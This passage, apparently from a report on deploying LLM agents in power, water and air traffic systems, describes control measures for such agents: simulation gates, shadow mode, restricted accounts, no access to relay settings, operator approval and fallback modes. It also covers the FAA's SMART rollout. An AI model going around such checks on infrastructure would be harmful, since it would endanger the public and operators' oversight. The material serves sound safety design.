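The test also catches commands that look harmless. An agent might propose switching off one of the three lines for maintenance while they carry a total of 1,000 MW. The other two would then carry 500 MW each, exactly their rating, so the command would pass a check of ratings alone. But if either line then failed, the other would have to carry all 1,000 MW, so the operator must cut the flow to 500 MW before switching off the first line.

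The blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows how relays can spread a failure. An overloaded line in Ohio had no short circuit, but a relay disconnected it because its low voltage and high current resembled those caused by a distant short circuit. Other lines and generators then tripped across the region within minutes. The operators did not know that the control room's alarm software had failed nearly two hours earlier.

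Losing generation is even more urgent. When demand exceeds supply, spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls at an initial rate of

f₀ × d / 2H

where f₀ is the normal frequency, d is the shortfall as a share of the generating capacity running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply full output. On a 60 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds, a sudden 5% shortfall makes the frequency fall by 0.375 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 59.5 Hz in 1.3 seconds. At around that level, North American grids start to disconnect customers automatically to save the rest. Traffic-R1, the small LLM that chose signal phases, took up to two seconds on average to reply.

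### Language models on simulated grids

Researchers have therefore tried LLMs on planning and analysis. In *GridMind* (2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, an operator asks a question in ordinary language, and LLM agents call conventional programs that calculate power flows and run the N-1 test. Every model tested gave correct solutions on standard test networks, and the smaller models were faster than the larger ones and about as accurate. This is good evidence that an LLM can operate the tools, but weaker evidence about the model's own judgment on power flows, since the conventional programs do the arithmetic.

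*Grid-Agent* (2025) gives the model more to do. When a line is overloaded or a voltage is outside its limits, a planning agent proposes a series of actions, such as opening or closing switches, using batteries or disconnecting some customers. A validation agent first tests the plan in a simulation and rolls back steps that make matters worse. The test networks included ones with 30 and 69 nodes, whereas a model of a large real grid has tens of thousands.

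Testing a plan in simulation before carrying it out is sensible and resembles the gate in the diversion example. Rollback is much less useful on a live grid, because an operator can close a switch again in seconds, but that doesn't restart generators that have already shut down. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed about half a minute after the first large losses of generation, and restoring them took until the next morning.

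Shadow mode, approved plans, tested releases and a narrow account for the agent would all transfer directly to a grid control room. The gate would also need contingency analysis, so that it rejected any action that left the grid unable to survive the next fault. Because many relays accept changes over a network, the agent would need to have no access to relay settings.

The manual reset also needs changing for power grids. When a conflict monitor trips, it keeps a junction's signals flashing until a technician resets it. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning, so breakers often reconnect the line automatically after a short pause and lock out only if the fault is still there. If every trip had to wait for a technician, the grid would be short of lines during a storm.

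### Water: hours of storage, seconds of surge

Waterworks use interlocks, which are fixed rules that stop a machine or keep it from starting when a measured condition is wrong. A float switch at the top of a tank can cut the power to the filling pump, and a flow switch can stop a chemical pump when no water is moving past the switch. A switch wired directly to a pump works even when the control software commands the pump to run. Some plants also feed chemicals from a small tank that holds about a day's supply, which limits how much a runaway pump can add.

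Most water processes are slow. Suppose a town uses 500 cubic metres an hour and its tank holds 6,000. If an agent wrongly stops the pump when the tank is full, the town has 12 hours of water left. An operator who notices after two hours can restart the pump before anyone loses supply.

A 2021 incident in Oldsmar, Florida, shows the value of this delay. An operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that reduces acidity, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and immediately set it back. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change. They first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later attributed it to an employee's mistake. The same safeguards would have applied whether a hacker, an employee or an LLM agent had entered the number.

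Pressure is the exception. When a valve stops moving water suddenly, it creates a pressure surge of

density × wave speed × change in flow speed

Suddenly closing a valve on water flowing at 1 metre per second causes a pressure surge of 1 million pascals, or 10 bar, above normal, assuming a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second. That can burst an old pipe. In a pipe 2 kilometres long, the pressure wave takes 4 seconds to travel to the far end and back, and a valve that closes in less time than that causes the full surge. The remedy is to fit a valve that cannot close quickly, whatever command it receives.

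Contamination is harder to contain because it can go unnoticed. A standard laboratory test for *E. coli* takes about 18 to 24 hours, so people may drink the water before operators know it is contaminated. Plants therefore filter and disinfect continuously and use faster indirect measurements, such as cloudiness and remaining chlorine. An agent that reduces the chlorine dose to save money should have a minimum dose that it cannot change.

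Operator approval transfers better to water than to power or air traffic, because many decisions can wait an hour. This claim is based on how water systems work, since there seems to be no published trial of an LLM agent running a real waterworks. Limits on commands also transfer, but they need to include a maximum speed for valves and pumps.

A water utility can safely switch off only part of its system. A plant can stop treating water until the storage tanks run out, but the pipes have to stay under pressure. If they lose pressure, dirty groundwater can enter through leaks, and fire hydrants stop working.

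### Air traffic: two layers that must agree

Controllers in the United States normally keep airliners at cruising height at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots each would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds. If an LLM took that long to reply, the aircraft could lose all their horizontal separation in the meantime.

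A separate safety layer operates in the cockpit, below the air traffic controller. A collision-avoidance unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they could collide. When a possible collision is typically 15 to 35 seconds away, the units in the two aircraft coordinate without input from the ground, so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

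An independent safety layer can still fail if people don't know which layer to obey. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew followed the controller's order to descend despite their cockpit unit's instruction to climb, while the other crew's unit had instructed them to descend. Pilots must now follow the unit if the two conflict. A conflict monitor controls the relay, so the hardware determines which layer prevails.

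The cockpit layer also issues no instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft is below roughly 1,000 feet. An airliner and a military helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people.

*ChatATC* (Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include an employee of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes LLM agents for the slower work of managing air traffic flow. In earlier tests by the same group, using records of more than 80,000 decisions about delaying flights on the ground, the assistant could give the reason for a past delay programme and its length. It had trouble with questions such as which programme was longest, which ordinary database software answers reliably. Keith Button reports that Max Li of the University of Michigan, one of the group's leaders, got the idea from an officer who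 found certain traffic plans a pain to draft, and that Li is now also developing an LLM tool to train traffic managers.

### SMART at the Washington airports

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is the largest current deployment of AI in US air traffic management. The FAA began using it in limited mode around Washington on 21 September 2026. According to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026), it combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find likely congestion hours or days ahead. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) gives a longer range of weeks and even months.

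SMART can recommend flight schedules, routes and the order of arrivals. FAA specialists in Washington check each recommendation before it goes to a local facility, which may decline it, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). The software cannot control an aircraft. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART is at degree 1 on the scale used for road agents.

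There is no sign that SMART uses a language model. The FAA describes it as doing forecasting and planning, and Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, calls the method "predictive analytics". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI". But the FAA's public descriptions do not name the models, and in a letter of 9 October members of Congress asked which ones SMART uses and how the FAA validated them (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). SMART is therefore poor evidence about LLM agents, but it is useful for studying how an agency introduces AI advice.

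The letter describes a 90-day evaluation before nationwide use, which would have lasted until about 20 December. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by 12 November, after 52 days, SMART covered all 22 en route centres, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. Expanding to a few centres at a time and keeping the others as a comparison group for several months would have made the software's contribution much easier to measure.

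By mid-November, SMART had helped reroute only 180 flights, according to Slashdot. On average, each trip was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is three to four flights a day, so the specialists have plenty of time to check every recommendation. The United States handles roughly 45,000 flights a day. If SMART proposed changes to 1% of them and each check took three minutes, the checks would take about 22 hours of staff time a day. The published figures don't show whether controllers' workload changed, or how many recommendations the specialists or facilities rejected.

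Most of the criticism concerns testing and training. The letter's signatories had seen no safety evaluation and had heard that some safety staff got a few days' notice, or none. They also raise concerns about automation bias and ask whether a controller can still override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it. The question matters because two layers of approval can be weaker than they look if each group assumes the other has checked.

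Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes National Airport, wanted the FAA to suspend SMART until controllers had given feedback and independent stress tests had shown it was safe (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). A conversation with the FAA's administrator later eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The controllers' union complains that the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation (BigGo Finance, 2026, *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers*). In late November, House Democrats were still asking about testing, training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

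The limits on SMART's authority partly answer this criticism. A bad forecast would not directly steer two aircraft together, but it could send too many flights into one piece of airspace and overload the controllers there. Airlines have used similar software from SMART's vendor, Air Space Intelligence. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were sceptical at first and needed convincing that it was a decision aid, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Experience at one airline is a weak guide to the whole country's airspace, where advice to one airline affects the others.

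The approved-plan list would transfer almost unchanged to an LLM agent in air traffic flow management, since the FAA already keeps a playbook of prepared routes around bad weather. Shadow mode and planted errors would transfer too. The gate would have to check fuel and the workload of controllers along the new route, which have no close equivalent at a road junction. Approval does not work as a safeguard for keeping aircraft apart, because a controller doing that job has no time to review a model's reasoning.

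### Keep running in a simpler mode

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can stop when something breaks, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. The choice between them depends on what stopping costs. Let q be the probability that an agent is faulty, H the harm if it stays in charge while faulty, S the harm from stopping the whole system and M the cost of running in a simpler mode. Leaving the agent in charge costs q × H on average, so

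stopping is better than continuing when q > S / H

the simpler mode is better than continuing when q > M / H

Suppose the worst an agent could do, H, is a loss of 100 at both a road junction and a power grid. At the junction, switching to flashing red causes a loss of 2, so it is better than continuing once the chance of a fault passes 2%. On the grid, a deliberate blackout causes a loss of 100, so it is never better than continuing. But if conventional software can run the grid with an extra loss of only 1, the operator should switch to it at a 1% chance of a fault. Operators should still remove an agent from control quickly when they doubt it, but they need a replacement ready to take over.

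Road signals already fall back from adaptive control to timed plans, and they flash only if those plans fail too. Power, water and air traffic can also fall back to a simpler mode, but they have no equivalent of flashing signals. On a grid, the simpler mode is partly built into the generators. When the frequency of a 60 Hz grid drops by 0.1 Hz, a typical governor raises its generator's output by 3.3% of capacity, using only its own measurement of frequency. If the control room loses contact, the generators therefore keep sharing the load for a while.

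A simple mode that suits one fault can be wrong for another. In the Iberian blackout, voltage had risen too high, but the automatic scheme for disconnecting customers responds to low frequency. It could not stop the collapse, and disconnecting customers tends to push voltage up further.

The simple mode usually has less capacity as well. Suppose aircraft on one route fly at 450 knots, 5 nautical miles apart, so that 90 can pass in an hour. If controllers lose a tool and double the spacing, only 45 can. With 70 flights an hour already arriving, 25 would have to wait or go elsewhere in the first hour, on limited fuel. Controllers can order a ground stop, which keeps other aircraft at their departure airports, but it does nothing for those already in the air. (The United States had a nationwide ground stop on 13 November 2026, which SMART's vendor denies causing, according to Thakker (2026),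 in *FAA SMART AI Nationwide*.)

The fallback therefore limits how much an agent can safely improve the system, even when the agent works perfectly. Runtime assurance likewise requires that the standby be able to recover from every state the gate allows. If an agent could fit 90 flights an hour onto that route, the gate could accept them only if there were room and fuel for the 45 that the simpler mode could not handle. Under the N-1 test, likewise, the three power lines may carry only 1,000 MW between them, although they could carry 1,500.
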